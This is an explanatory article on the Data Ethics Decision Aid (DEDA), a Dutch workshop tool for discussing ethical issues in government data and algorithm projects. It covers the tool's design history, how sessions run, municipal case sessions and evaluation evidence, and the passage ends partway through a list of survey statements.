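# The Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA): design, use in Dutch government, and evidence

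## Why DEDA was built and how it took shape

The Data Ethics Decision Aid, or DEDA (in Dutch *De Ethische Data Assistent*), is a workshop tool that helps government teams identify the ethical issues in their own data projects. A data project here is any use of data, statistical models, algorithms or AI by an organisation for its policy or services. The tool consists of a large poster of questions, a handbook that explains them and a format for discussing them as a group. The Data School, a research and teaching group at Utrecht University formerly called Utrecht Data School, develops DEDA and offers it free online. Utrecht University's launch announcement, *Utrecht Data School develops Data Ethics Decision Aid*, lists data analysts, project managers and policy makers as DEDA's users.

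### What the law left open

In 2014 and 2015 the Dutch national government handed most social welfare tasks to the municipalities, including youth services, care for chronically ill and elderly residents, and help for unemployed people. *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)*, a 2021 paper by three of the tool's developers (Franzke, Muis and Schäfer), describes how the transfer strained municipal offices and their IT systems and pushed them to look for new ways of working. Data seemed to offer one, since the right analysis might help a city get money to eligible people at the right moment or predict where an early visit from a social worker would prevent higher costs later.

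Only a few cities had working applications, though, and officials mostly did not share what they learned with colleagues elsewhere. *Public Sector Data Ethics* (Taylor, Leenes and van Schendel, 2017), a report for the Dutch Interior Ministry, similarly found a lot of local experimentation and no easy way to find out which department was doing what.

Some government uses of data met fierce opposition. The best-known case is Systeem Risicoindicatie (SyRI), which combined data from many sources to detect benefit fraud. It drew widespread criticism and parliamentary inquiries while in use, and a Dutch court ruled it unlawful in February 2020. DEDA was nearly three years old by then, so the judgment cannot have prompted its development. SyRI shows how, until a court forbids a system, officials can run it even though many people object. Privacy law covers personal data in detail but leaves administrators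 much more discretion over whether to use an algorithm at all, or whether to give the people whose data it uses a say in its design. Municipalities will use that discretion differently because their councils hold different values.

The Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) was the obvious tool for catching problems early. Since 25 May 2018 the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, has required one whenever an organisation processes personal data in a way that poses a high privacy risk. The organisation describes the processing, sets out the risks, argues that the processing is necessary and proportionate, and lists the measures it will take to reduce the risks. Judging proportionality involves some weighing of values, but only where personal data is concerned. Among the municipal applications that Franzke and colleagues list is analysis that predicts how subsidence affects real estate. Such a model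 might use no personal data and so require no DPIA, but the team could still have good reason to worry about how its predictions would affect homeowners. A DPIA also does not require anyone to ask which values a project reflects or changes, and the developers wanted to fill this gap.

DEDA's developers never offered it as a replacement for a privacy impact assessment. The first Dutch manual, Utrecht Data School's *De Ethische Data Assistent* (2017), told teams to carry out an assessment after the session whenever personal data was involved. Utrecht's own privacy regulation required this before the GDPR applied. In the current handbook, Data School's *Data Ethics Decision Aid* (2026), the assessment is required only where the privacy risk is high.

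Taylor and colleagues saw the same gap, finding that existing supervisors such as the Dutch Data Protection Authority looked at legality rather than ethics. They proposed setting principles centrally and having oversight structures apply them sector by sector, with some public reporting. DEDA instead places the ethical discussion within the team building the project, and gives no outsider the power to stop the project.

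### Two ideas behind the design

Value-sensitive design, an approach associated mainly with Batya Friedman, starts from the claim that technology has values built into it, whether or not its makers intended any. For example, if a model labels some benefit claims "risk of fraud", somebody decided which score counts as a risk, and that decision is a judgement about people even though it looks like arithmetic. On this view, designers should make such choices openly and revisit them throughout the project with others who have a stake in the result, because a single yes or no at the start is not enough. This is why the developers want teams to use DEDA during development or redevelopment, when they can still change the project, and why they built the tool around a conversation between people with different jobs.

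The other idea is ethical pluralism, which the developers took from the philosopher Charles Ess. Ess argues that people or cultures that seem to disagree about norms are often interpreting or applying the same norm differently. For example, two groups can both care about privacy but want very different rules on what a government may know about its residents. This view is more hopeful than relativism because it holds that there is often some common ground to find. The developers therefore did not base DEDA on any one moral theory. The poster does not rank its principles, and the process does not produce a score. As a result, the group has to settle the matter itself when its members' interpretations still differ.

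### How DEDA differs from other aids

Many ethics aids for data and AI already existed when Franzke and colleagues published their article, and the researchers sort these aids into three groups. Manifestos and guidelines state abstract principles with little or no help in applying them. Checklists and canvases (posters with labelled boxes to fill in) break the subject into topics. Process-oriented frameworks take a team through applying ethics to an actual project. The developers place DEDA in this third group.

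When organisations came to the Data School, the alternative they mentioned most often was Tada, a manifesto from the City of Amsterdam and the Amsterdam Economic Board, made in cooperation with Waag Society. In 2020 the ethics scholars Merel Noorman and Linnet Taylor, whom Franzke and colleagues cite, praised Tada for its attention to core values but criticised it for offering too little guidance on individual cases. With DEDA, a group instead starts with one case and the values its own organisation already professes, and any general rules come later.

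The Open Data Institute's Data Ethics Canvas is more similar to DEDA. It is also a poster, and many of its fourteen areas overlap with DEDA's questions. Franzke and colleagues call it very useful but think DEDA goes further in involving the participants. The DEDA poster has blank space next to the questions for action points, which are tasks the group records when it cannot answer a question or finds that something must change. The poster also separates questions about the data from general questions about responsibility and social impact, which makes it easier to assign an action point to someone with the right skills.

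DEDA's own developers made this comparison, and the difference between the two products may be smaller than it sounds. The Open Data Institute has since added a training course to its canvas, and DEDA, as its developers concede, is itself a canvas. They put it in the process-oriented group because it comes with a workshop and a facilitator, who leads the session and presses the group with questions. A team that downloads the poster and fills it in unaided has something much closer to a plain canvas.

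### From a list of values to a poster on the table

While studying public debates online, the Data School noticed how few guidelines existed for responsible data practices, according to Utrecht University's *We want to take part in shaping the digital society*, an interview with Schäfer and Muis. Data analysts at the City of Utrecht were struggling with the same problem, and the municipality commissioned DEDA. The researchers used participatory action research, in which researchers and participants decide together on a step, try it, study what happened and repeat the process.

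They began with eight interviews of about fifty minutes each in December 2015 and January 2016. The interviewees included a municipal privacy officer, a security officer, an open data coordinator and an analyst whose company sold datasets to municipalities. Ten questions covered their role and daily work, the ethical difficulties they ran into and what they would expect of an ethics tool. The security officer complained of having far too much information, little of it useful, and said, "We have to ask the right questions to get the right answers." Interviewees asked for guidance through the process and for a way to show the public that the city did not use data arbitrarily.

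All eight interviewees spoke as professionals rather than as residents affected by a data project, which is a little surprising for a tool with roots in value-sensitive design. Franzke and colleagues later admitted that in the first versions they had not seen how urgent communication between municipality and citizens was. The choice of interviewees probably contributed to this oversight.

The first prototype, version 0.1, was close to a generic list of values and rules for treating data responsibly, and it gave officials very little guidance on their own projects. The researchers took it to a one-hour focus group of civil servants at the municipality and rebuilt it in modules, so that a team could consider informed consent, bias or privacy separately. They also added a list of exit strategies for changing a project's design or dropping it. Two more problems emerged when the same civil servants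 met again. The tool did not get people talking to each other, and the relevant questions changed as data moved from collection to use and reuse.

The third prototype was a poster for the middle of a table, with sections that follow the life of a dataset. Users still wanted fewer questions and an easier tool, and one objected that "too much work needs to be done individually". The developers responded with a layout meant for group discussion and added space for users to record their deliberation, either on the poster or on a separate sheet.

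In November 2016 the developers showed the first stable version to ten researchers with experience of data ethics, including two professors, an ethicist from the Rathenau Institute and several doctoral students. The researchers liked it, so the developers made no further changes. One professor warned of a "bottleneck of control", the danger that ethics would be reduced to one more impact assessment. Franzke and colleagues answer that DEDA is not a checklist, because each question calls for an extensive response. That was only partly true at first. The English manual of version 1.0, Utrecht Data School's *Data Ethics Decision Aid* (2017), includes answer sheets with yes/no boxes for many of the questions, though the next version leaves these sheets out.

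### The step that civil servants could not use

Testing with researchers did not reveal the tool's biggest flaw, because they were the wrong people to find it. The flaw was in step three of the first poster, Utrecht Data School's *Data Ethics Decision Aid* (2017), which had teams apply moral theory to their project. The team appointed a devil's advocate and then considered the project from four schools of thought. For utilitarianism, it asked which outcome was best for most of those involved, and for Kantianism, whether the project respected everyone's autonomy. For virtue ethics, it asked what the kind of person they would want to be would do. For moral particularism, the view that right and wrong depend wholly on the situation, it looked for problems specific to that project. The manual had about a page on each theory, including the standard objections.

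The ten researchers worked well with this. Civil servants found it too complex and at times confusing, which Franzke and colleagues attributed to their lack of training in philosophy. The manual's example of a city that tracks people's phones to improve public transport suggests another reason. A Kantian would forbid the tracking if people had not consented, while a utilitarian would weigh the gain in welfare against the loss of privacy and might well allow it. The developers wanted participants to notice this ambiguity, which a philosopher would treat as the start of an argument. But a project team that has to make a decision is left with two conflicting verdicts and no way to choose between them.

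The developers replaced the step with a review of the project against the organisation's explicit values. By November 2019, according to Utrecht Data School's *De Ethische Data Assistent* (2019), participants wrote down values at the start of the workshop and returned to them at the end, when each participant explained where a value appeared in the project. If a value was missing, the group discussed whether the project had to change.

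The municipality's own values, which replaced Kant's principle, are easier to use but don't provide an external standard. An organisation that prized efficiency above everything could in principle pass its own test. The fixed questions on the poster reduce this risk somewhat, since a team has to consider discrimination and the law whatever its values are. The approach also assumes that an organisation's staff share values. Franzke and colleagues found that most government employees could name shared values, but that companies often had difficulty doing so.

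### Versions

Version 1.0 came out in March 2017. The version 2.0 handbook, Utrecht Data School's *De Ethische Data Assistent* (2018), dates from November 2018. It still has the moral theories as background reading, as does the version 3.0 handbook from November 2019. Version 3.1 has several editions: an English poster of February 2020, Utrecht Data School's *Data Ethics Decision Aid* (2020); a Dutch handbook of June 2022, Utrecht Data School's *De Ethische Data Assistent* (2022); and a revised English poster of October 2022, Utrecht Data School's *Data Ethics Decision Aid* (2022), with a new cluster on future scenarios. Franzke and colleagues label the poster "version 2.0, 2020" in their 2021 article, which does not match the dates on these files. Version 4.0 is current. Its poster, Data School's *Data Ethics Decision Aid* (2025), appeared in October 2025 with new questions on data sovereignty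 and climate. Its handbook followed in February 2026, without the chapter on moral theories.

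## How a DEDA session works

A DEDA session lasts three to four hours and uses a real project from the organisation. Data School's *DEDA Handbook* (2026) says that any data project with potential ethical pitfalls is suitable. Four to eight people sit around each poster. Larger parties split into groups, each with its own poster, and share their findings at the end. Data School itself runs in-house workshops for up to 25 people.

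### Who sits at the table

DEDA's developers want people from different disciplines to take part in a session. Utrecht Data School's *Op weg naar een datagedreven gemeente* (2021), a study of data projects in Dutch municipalities, lists a privacy officer, a data analyst, the project leader, a policy officer, a communications adviser and someone who knows the subject from practice, but no residents. The researchers would also like a politician to attend, because politicians have a mandate to choose between competing public values, but they acknowledge that this is not always feasible. If an outside company is building the system, it should send someone too. Groups without the supplier had gaps in their knowledge and answered the questions more slowly and less fully than groups that included it.

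A facilitator leads the session and another person takes notes. Franzke and colleagues found that most civil servants hardly looked at the written material and wanted someone to walk them through it. The researchers also worried that a group on its own would rush through the poster by postponing every hard question, so they required a facilitator for a first run and offered training for staff who wanted to take over the role later. They can't enforce the requirement, since anyone can download the poster.

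### Values and opening questions

After a short summary of the case, each participant writes one or two personal values and one or two of the organisation's values, each on a separate sticky note. They do this alone, before any discussion, and keep the notes in front of them.

The group then works through the 49 numbered questions on Data School's version 4.0 poster. The note-taker writes the answers and action points on sticky notes. Participants may skip topics that do not apply and technical questions that come too early for the project, though the developers recommend returning to the technical questions later.

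Six introductory questions cover the reason for the project, its content, its goal, the actions that will follow from its results, the people it affects and any problems the group already sees. Utrecht Data School's researchers found that differences in expectations emerged when a group tried to state the project's purpose. For example, if a municipality wants to predict which households will fall into serious debt, one official may expect social workers to visit those households and offer help, while another expects to use the predictions to check for benefit fraud. They need to find this out before they discuss the quality of the data.

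### The technical questions

The first cluster is about data sources. Participants list every dataset and where it came from, discuss how long the data will stay valid and consider who is "missing or underrepresented". For example, a debt model based only on people who once asked the municipality for help would have little information about people who never ask. The handbook also warns about proxies, which are neutral-looking characteristics that reveal something about a protected one. Low literacy, for instance, can be a proxy for a person's origin. If this starts a long argument about bias in general, the facilitator should postpone it until the bias cluster.

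DEDA has nine questions about algorithms, more than about any other topic. The group has to explain why the project needs an algorithm and say whether anyone considered other options. It also discusses whether the output is decisive or advisory, and "how much leeway" a person has to deviate from it. The developers are concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a system's answer too easily because it seems automatically correct. An official who is allowed to overrule the debt model may still never do it, so another question covers the knowledge and skills that this supervisory role requires.

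The last two algorithm questions concern performance and errors. For models with yes/no outcomes, the handbook explains three common measures:

- Precision is the share of the model's positive predictions that are right.
- Recall is the share of the real positive cases that the model finds.
- Accuracy is the share of all its predictions that are right.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 households will fall into serious debt, and the model flags 100 households, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 40%, its recall is 80% and its accuracy is 93%. A model that flagged no households would be 95% accurate but wouldn't identify anyone who needed help. High accuracy is therefore not enough, and the group still has to discuss the 60 households that would get an unnecessary visit and the 10 that would miss a visit they needed.

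The other technical clusters are shorter. For anonymisation, the group has to say how it verified that nobody can trace the data back to individuals, because postcode, age and gender together may identify someone even after the names are removed. If the group used pseudonyms instead, it has to say who holds the key that reverses them. For visualisation, participants think of another way to show the results. A map that colours some streets red and others green suggests a judgement about the people who live there. The questions on access and reuse cover who can see the raw data, how the organisation monitors this and whether the data suits any other purpose. Data valid for one project may not be valid for the next, and the GDPR restricts new uses of personal data.

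### The societal questions

DEDA has only three questions about privacy: which laws and guidelines apply, whether the privacy officer is involved, and whether the team has done a DPIA. Detailed privacy work belongs in the DPIA.

The bias cluster opens with "What is your gut feeling about the project?" The developers treat an uneasy feeling as an early sign that something may be wrong and want the group to investigate it. They argue that even an unfounded worry can be useful, because outsiders may react to the algorithm in the same way. The group then considers whether the project could discriminate against or stigmatise people, and whether its results could return as new input and reinforce inequalities. The handbook's example of such a feedback loop is a system that plans police patrols. More patrols in one neighbourhood find more crime there, so the system sends still more patrols, while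 the police overlook other neighbourhoods.

Under transparent communication, participants consider whether the project could cause "public outrage, now or in the future". They also discuss whether the people affected can object to the results or opt out. Organisations often think about communication only after something has gone wrong, and these questions are meant to prompt them to think about it earlier. The developers accept that some models are too complex to explain in plain language, and want those models to be open to critical questioning instead.

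The organisation cluster covers responsibility and the project's effects on staff. The group names who is ultimately responsible and checks that this person's tasks are clear. It also considers deskilling, where technology gradually takes over specialised work and employees lose the ability to do it well. This could happen to social workers who stop assessing households themselves because a model has already ranked the households.

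The group discusses future scenarios last. One topic is function creep, which means using information for a purpose other than the original one, as when an employer installs entry gates for security and later uses the records to monitor individual employees. Other questions cover control over the data, dependence on suppliers, the effect on climate goals, how the team will measure success and when it will evaluate the project. The group also considers whether long-term effects change its answers, and may reopen matters it had already settled.

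### Returning to the values

Participants now return to their values and take turns sticking each one next to the part of the poster where the project affects that value most. A value may turn out to be irrelevant. The handbook's example is "loyalty" in a project that counts passers-by anonymously. The project may also conflict with a value, for instance if someone wrote down "transparency" and the answers show that the project is not transparent. The group then discusses what to change.

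The group then answers four closing questions. For one, it reviews its action points and states the conditions under which the project can or cannot proceed. For another, it judges how well the project safeguards the values, and the version on Data School's Dutch poster also covers whether the values need extra action. The other two cover the main ethical issues and any unexpected insights.

DEDA produces no score, so a project cannot pass or fail. Alizadeh Westerling, who had helped lead two workshops for the Finnish city of Espoo, writes in *The 1st International DEDA Seminar* that nobody gets an "ethics stamp" or certificate for using DEDA. The group's conclusion isn't binding. Utrecht Data School's researchers reason that if the group has made an action point a condition and nobody carries it out, the group has decided that the project cannot go ahead. But they leave it to the group to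 make sure the work gets done, and a manager who ignores the conditions breaks no rule of the tool. DEDA doesn't require residents to take part, so a team can discuss whether people may object to its project without hearing from any residents.

### Reasons for the design

DEDA's developers want questions that need more than a yes or a no, and version 4.0 comes closer to this than version 3.1 did. On Utrecht Data School's October 2022 poster, a team could answer "yes" to "Have you checked the quality of the data set(s)?" and move on. In version 4.0, the team has to say when and how it assesses the quality. A question about whether the data had an "expiration date" is now about how long the data will be valid. Some yes/no questions remain, such as the one about the DPIA, and the facilitator has to press for a fuller answer to these.

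The questions are arranged in a spiral, so nobody can read them all from one seat and participants have to read them aloud to each other, which gets everyone talking. The developers chose this layout to weaken hierarchies, for example between bosses and employees or between men and women. Utrecht Data School's *DEDA Handbook* (2022), written for version 3.1, says the concern was that people who disagree with the dominant opinion in a group tend to keep quiet, perhaps because they are afraid of saying something stupid. Franzke and colleagues report that the spiral helped people speak up, but this is their impression from leading workshops, and they did not compare it with an ordinary list. Participants who read a question aloud also do not have to answer it, so junior staff can still defer to their manager.

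The poster has space for notes next to the questions, so the finished poster serves as a record. The developers hoped that journalists, council members or residents could request this record and check how a team had reached its design decisions. Teams can also use it to explain why they rejected certain options, since people easily forget the reasons once a project is running.

Some of these features do not carry over to the online form. Utrecht Data School developed DEDA Remote, an interactive PDF for groups that meet by video call, in April and May 2020, when the pandemic prevented them from meeting in person. In the October 2022 edition (Utrecht Data School, *DEDA Remote*, 2022), the project leader answers the opening questions in advance and presents the answers in five minutes before the group discusses them. This saves time, but the person with perhaps the largest stake in the project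 describes it first. The group also types its answers into text boxes on a shared form, so participants no longer need to read to each other.

### What changed in version 4.0

Both posters have 49 questions, so the developers had to drop some to make room for new ones. They merged the twelve topics of version 3.1 into ten and moved data sources ahead of algorithms. They also replaced the clusters on responsibility, communication and transparency with two clusters, one on transparent communication and one on organisation.

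Apart from the questions on data sovereignty and climate, most of the additions concern algorithms and the organisation's own staff. They cover why a project needs an algorithm, which criteria the team used to evaluate it, what skills a human supervisor would need and how employees' work would change. Version 3.1 had no questions on these topics. The developers also dropped a question about working with commercial partners and one about how to communicate if something fails.

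Two smaller changes may matter more in practice. Version 3.1 ended with an instruction to write down an "action holder", the person responsible, for each action point. The new poster has no such step, so a group can finish without making anyone responsible for its tasks. The questions about involvement, objections and opting out now refer to "stakeholders" instead of "citizens". The new word covers more people, including employees, but a team could now answer the question about involvement by describing its meetings with a supplier. By contrast, the Finnish version of DEDA has an added topic on engaging citizens and end-users, according to Alizadeh Westerling.

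### A session in Groningen

On 2 June 2020, municipal officials in Groningen used an earlier version of DEDA to discuss new software for the city's social services. They split into two groups, each with its own facilitator. Gemeente Groningen's *Verslag sessie met De Ethische Data Assistent (DEDA)* (2020) records both groups' conclusions.

Group 1 spent much of its time working out what the project was. Its members did not yet agree on the scope, the data or the goal. Nearly all the data-related topics led to long discussions, especially algorithms. The members worried about using more information than a task required and about whether the municipality could explain complex algorithms. They also feared that the project was too large for people to keep the whole in view, and that it might lack direction and IT expertise.

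Group 2 had trouble choosing the municipality's three most important values and ended up with nine. Its best discussion was about the practical question of whether a neighbour should be able to look at a resident's file if the resident wants this. Helpfulness is a reason to allow it, since some people need help with their paperwork, but reliability is a reason for caution, since the municipality may have only a dubious e-mail address to go on. The group concluded that the municipality must be able to check who the neighbour is and whether the resident has properly authorised them. A general commitment to both values would not have revealed this problem, which a software team can address.

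The groups also differed on who was ultimately responsible for the project. Group 1 could not say and made finding out an important action point, while group 2 was certain it was the director who had commissioned the project. The report notes this difference but still lists the question among group 1's action points. Some participants were not on the project team and did not know the project well, which probably explains the difference. The session revealed that colleagues lacked basic information about the project, but it also shows how much the result can depend on who sits at which table.

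Both groups were willing to continue the project, but on different conditions. Group 1 required it to contribute to all its goals, including transparency and more efficient, proactive and integrated services. Apart from transparency, this is close to requiring that the project succeed. Group 2's conditions had more ethical content. It wanted clear and active communication about the project's purpose and access to residents' data, and it wanted politicians to help decide how far the city should go with algorithms.

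Group 2's action points were to hold a public and political debate on that last issue and to build support among residents and employees. The group had noticed that even a technical term like "central database" could quickly provoke outrage. But a project group cannot hold a citywide debate by itself, and the report gives no deadline or responsible person for any of the action points.

The report eventually became public, much as the DEDA developers had hoped such records would. In December 2022 someone filed an open-government request for the city's documents about algorithms. In March 2023, nearly three years after the session, Gemeente Groningen decided to release them without personal data (*WOO verzoek*, 2023).

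## Who uses DEDA and what happens after a session

Groningen is one of many Dutch public bodies that have held a DEDA session, but nobody has an exact count. In January 2021 DEDA's developers reported that more than 30 Dutch government organisations had used it, and said that free downloads made its use hard to track. Besides municipalities, Franzke and colleagues name two national users, the Association of Netherlands Municipalities (VNG) and the Ministry of General Affairs (the prime minister's department).

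Siffels, van den Berg and colleagues (2022), in *Public Values and Technological Change*, give a later figure of over sixty organisations. It covers workshops that the Data School ran itself, including a few at companies, so it does not show that government use doubled in a year. The researchers also thank the participants of sixty-three workshops. If both totals cover the same period, hardly any organisation hired the Data School twice. Some organisations may have kept using the free poster on their own, as the developers hoped, but neither figure would include that use.

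By 2022 the VNG had made DEDA part of the Data Awareness Day it regularly holds for municipalities and had hired a DEDA adviser. The consultancy Verdonck Kloosters & Associates had a licence to carry out DEDA assessments. The Data School has since made a version for the media sector, which *Dringende Dataverhalen* (Bijleveld, 2026) illustrates with stories about data projects.

Beyond the workshops in Espoo, DEDA's use outside the Netherlands is harder to establish. The Data School publishes the poster and handbook in English, but that doesn't show that people abroad use them.

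### When an assessment is compulsory

Most organisations hold a DEDA session because somebody there wants one, but a few public bodies require some kind of ethical assessment. Siffels and colleagues describe a large, unnamed municipality whose council required one for every data project in addition to the privacy assessment. The municipality used DEDA to meet this requirement for several projects. Utrecht's coalition agreement, the programme of its governing parties, also provides for ethical impact assessments, according to Utrecht Data School. These may not always use DEDA, because although Utrecht commissioned it, the city also tests digital applications against its own values model, Uthiek.

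Hollands Kroon, a municipality in the north-west of the Netherlands, names DEDA in its *Strategisch AI-Beleid*, published on 23 March 2026. The policy requires "DPIAs, IAMAs and/or DEDAs" for AI systems that affect privacy, carry risks or have consequences for society. IAMA is the Dutch abbreviation for the Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment (FRAIA), a separate instrument for checking algorithms against human rights. Because of the "and/or", staff could comply without ever holding a DEDA session.

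The policy's glossary does not help them choose. It defines DPIA but has no entry for DEDA. It also describes "FRIA" as a test of "Fairness, Responsibility, Inclusiveness and Accountability", although the abbreviation usually refers to the fundamental rights impact assessment in the EU's AI Act.

Beuningen, near Nijmegen, goes further in one respect, since its council requires an ethical impact analysis for every AI application. The analysis form in Gemeente Beuningen's *AI- en Algoritmebeleid 2025* (2025) closely resembles DEDA version 3.1. It also divides considerations into data-related and general ones, and it includes many of the same questions, such as who holds the key that reverses the pseudonyms. The resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence, but Beuningen does not count as a documented user because the policy never mentions DEDA.

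Beuningen took over many of DEDA's questions but left out the workshop, where they were meant to start a discussion. An employee fills in the form and shares it with the privacy team and the information manager, and the three parties assess the project together. There is no facilitator, and nobody writes down values at the start. The last question is how to address the problems "so that the project can go ahead after all", whereas a DEDA group also has to consider whether the project should stop.

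### How DEDA enters an organisation

Much of what is known about how officials come to use DEDA is from Utrecht Data School's study for the VNG, published in February 2021. The researchers planned to spend time inside seven municipalities: Almere, The Hague, Eindhoven, Heusden, Hilversum, Leeuwarden and Rotterdam. They wanted to follow a data project in each, interview the people working on it and see what difference a DEDA workshop made.

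The plan proved hard to carry out. Almere had already built and tested a model, while Leeuwarden was still defining its project and Eindhoven could not propose a specific one. Then COVID-19 sent officials home and took up most of their time. Hilversum withdrew because it was short of resources and had lost its project leader. Only three of the other six municipalities held a DEDA workshop, two of them online. The researchers therefore relied more on documents and video interviews, and widened their subject to the conditions municipalities need for responsible data projects.

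Because three workshops cannot show much about a tool's effects, the researchers' chapter on DEDA also draws on their nearly five years of leading sessions elsewhere and cites a thesis by an outsider, van Wijk. Their account of how DEDA enters an organisation is best read as the impression of experienced facilitators who also developed the tool, although few other people have seen as many sessions.

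In the researchers' experience, the idea of holding a DEDA workshop almost always comes from one employee or a small group, and hardly ever from politicians. The employee may be a data scientist, a policy officer, a manager or the data protection officer, who independently monitors whether the organisation complies with privacy law. Usually this person has noticed that nobody is giving direction on data and ethics. They then have to persuade enough colleagues to give up half a day, which is difficult when the workshop is not part of a larger programme. Support from senior management helps, but the researchers did not know how often employees had it.

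The interviews suggest why the initiative has to come from lower in the organization. Officials knew about DPIAs, but many treated ethics as another word for privacy and left it to the privacy officer. The researchers found no municipal documents that gave ethical guidance, so how much ethical attention a project received depended on who worked on it. Some officials wanted an ethics committee. Others thought a committee would let everyone else stop taking responsibility, and one remarked that nothing is as pleasant as having somebody else carry it. Officials also feared that politicians, if involved, would obstruct a project to avoid bad publicity.

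The researchers strongly recommend having the privacy officer or data protection officer at the session. These officers are busy, and project teams often contact them late. At one municipality, a refusal from the privacy officer would have ended a project that had been running for two years.

Data protection officers often told the researchers that a DEDA session made the DPIA quicker and easier. This is plausible, because by the end of a session the group has written down the project's purpose, its data sources and who has access to them, and a DPIA needs much of the same information. The officers also liked sharing responsibility with colleagues, since they sometimes felt solely responsible for the subject. The study gives no figures on the time saved, and the officers may have been more positive because they were speaking to DEDA's developers.

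### What the facilitators observed

Siffels and colleagues used the workshops to study local government. At least two researchers attended each session so that they could both lead the discussion and take notes. Their chapter analyses the notes from eleven workshops. The researchers were involved in what they studied, since they gave expert opinions during the sessions and the Data School charged for the workshops. They argue that this role gave them access that an ordinary researcher would not have had.

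One of their main findings is that people need to understand data to discuss its ethics well. At one large municipality, the discussion flowed easily because participants knew both the data and the policy area. At another, participants did not understand anonymisation or pseudonymisation. Without that knowledge, a group can hardly judge whether someone could identify residents from a dataset.

Municipalities also depend on outside firms because they lack expertise. At a session in December 2018, nobody from the municipality could explain why its project needed certain techniques, except that an outside party had recommended them. The data protection officer at the session had never heard of the project, and he told the researchers afterwards that he would never approve it.

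In some sessions, participants discovered that a seemingly technical choice was political. One large government organisation was modernising its website and could either show everyone the same pages or tailor them to each visitor. Nobody had thought this controversial until the workshop, when participants realised that a personalised site would end citizens' equal access to government information and that somebody would have to decide what each person saw. They concluded that they had no mandate to make this choice and that politicians should discuss it.

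The researchers were impressed by how readily civil servants thought about the public. A small municipality wanted an algorithm to find residents at risk of serious debt, and its staff kept returning to how it would feel if an official turned up unannounced to offer help. Employees of companies found this harder. One suggested pretending, for the sake of efficiency, that the clients did not matter. The researchers had run only a few sessions at companies, so the difference may not hold more widely.

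They were less happy with compulsory sessions. In the municipality whose council had required ethical assessments, project managers called the workshop a *moetje*, something they had to do. The facilitators had to work harder to get people to consider whether the project should go ahead at all. Some participants seemed to believe that answering all the questions would make their project ethically sound. Others used the problems they found to change how they presented the project, for example by calling it a pilot. Some of these sessions also came so late in development that little except the presentation could still change.

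Obligation does not seem to prevent a good discussion, though. The dates of the field notes suggest that one of the workshops managers felt obliged to attend was also the one where the conversation flowed easily. Holding a workshop late in a project may do more harm than requiring it, so a council that wants to require ethical assessments could set a deadline early in the project. If sessions are voluntary, a project with no interested employee will probably never get one.

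### What becomes of the action points

The developers know much less about what happens after a session. Siffels and colleagues say they do not know how organisations carried out the decisions made in their workshops, and they call for research into long-term effects. When some municipalities asked at the end of a session what to do with the results, the facilitators replied that this was for the municipality to decide.

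Data School's *Data Ethics Decision Aid Handbook* (2026) suggests using the completed poster as the basis for a report on the project. The action points still have to be carried out, and according to Utrecht Data School, some are too large for a project team. If a team discovers that nobody in the municipality is clearly responsible for data projects, for instance, it cannot fix this itself. Its researchers expect the enthusiasm from a workshop to fade quickly unless management and politicians put ethics on their own agendas.

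This fits how organisations usually start using DEDA. An employee who struggled to get eight colleagues to attend an afternoon session is unlikely to have the authority to reassign responsibilities. But the researchers did not track which action points lapsed, so they cannot say how common the problem is or whether management support would solve it.

The water authority Wetterskip Fryslân looked back on its DEDA session. It wanted to use drones to inspect the flood defences on the island of Schiermonnikoog, which are hard to assess from the ground. The area includes a military cemetery and a landing site for ambulance helicopters, and people walk there. Digital Government's *Practical insights from using the ethical tool DEDA* (2026) describes a session whose participants included a drone pilot, data analysts, lawyers, privacy officers, managers and communications advisers.

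The group discussed what should happen if a drone filmed someone committing an offence. Reporting it might be responsible, but it could also draw the pilot personally into the case. "Wait, that's me down there!" the pilot said. Ingrid Hazelhoff, the authority's data ethics adviser, recalls that this caught everyone's attention, since many of the participants worked in an office. Without the pilot there, the group might easily have missed this risk.

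The authority carried out some of the action points. It improved communication about requests for drone flights and put up signs to tell the public about the flights. It also held an evaluation six months after the session. The main result was greater awareness, and participants said they understood each other's views better. Annet Wieringa, who manages the authority's digitalisation programme, valued the conversations even more than the action points.

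The signs are a change that visitors to the island can see. The rest of the evidence is weaker because it is what participants and two employees reported about their own organisation. The article does not identify the action points the authority left undone or mention any visitors or residents taking part in the session.

### DEDA beside the legal assessments

No Dutch or EU law requires a DEDA session. When the GDPR requires a DPIA, a municipality cannot substitute a DEDA session, even if its policy, like Hollands Kroon's, joins the two with "and/or".

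The AI Act, which takes effect in stages, adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for public bodies that use certain high-risk AI systems. Before first using such a system, they have to describe which groups it may affect, how it could harm those groups and how people will oversee it. VNG (2025) analysed what the Act means for municipalities and concluded that the procedure for assessing fundamental rights still needed work and that municipalities needed more staff, expertise and money to take their duties seriously.

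The FRAIA covers similar issues, and an organisation can require it of its own staff, as Hollands Kroon does with its list of options. Public bodies often find the FRAIA a lot of work, so the Interior Ministry has commissioned a shorter preliminary version to help them decide whether they need the full assessment.

These assessments start from legal rights rather than the organisation's own values. A DEDA group can also discuss questions that the law doesn't settle, such as whether a visit meant to help would feel patronising. DEDA also covers more projects, including those that use algorithms outside the AI Act's definition of AI. Data School points out that such algorithms can have just as much impact. For instance, a simple set of rules written by officials might wrongly stop someone's benefits.

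It makes sense to hold the DEDA session first and reuse the answers in later assessments. For example, the group's notes on who can overrule an algorithm would be useful in both a fundamental rights assessment and a DPIA. The notes would still need checking against the law, since a DEDA group may not include a lawyer.

It is doubtful that municipalities will find time for all this. Gemeente Deventer's *Bestuurlijke reactie rekenkamerrapport AI* (2025), the city's response to an audit of its use of AI, includes the finding that nobody had carried out the compulsory DPIAs in the cases examined. An organisation that skips legally required assessments seems unlikely to set aside an afternoon for a voluntary DEDA session. It might still benefit from one, since the poster's question about the DPIA would reveal the omission.

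## What the evaluations found and what critics of ethics toolkits say

The evidence on DEDA comes mainly from a survey by its developers and a master's thesis with three case studies. Most of the criticism concerns ethics toolkits in general, meaning ready-made sets of questions, cards, canvases or checklists for handling ethical issues in technology. Only some of this criticism fits DEDA well.

### The participant survey

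Franzke and colleagues collected 136 responses at 12 DEDA workshops in 2018 and early 2019. Participants rated five statements about themselves on a five-point scale, from total disagreement to total agreement, before the workshop and again afterwards. The statements follow Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education that ranks kinds of knowledge from simple recall upwards:

- Remembering: I know the benefits and pitfalls of data projects.
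- Understanding: I can describe why data ethics matters to society.
- Applying: I can put my gut feeling about ethical pitfalls into words.
- Analysing: I can justify my decisions about data processing.
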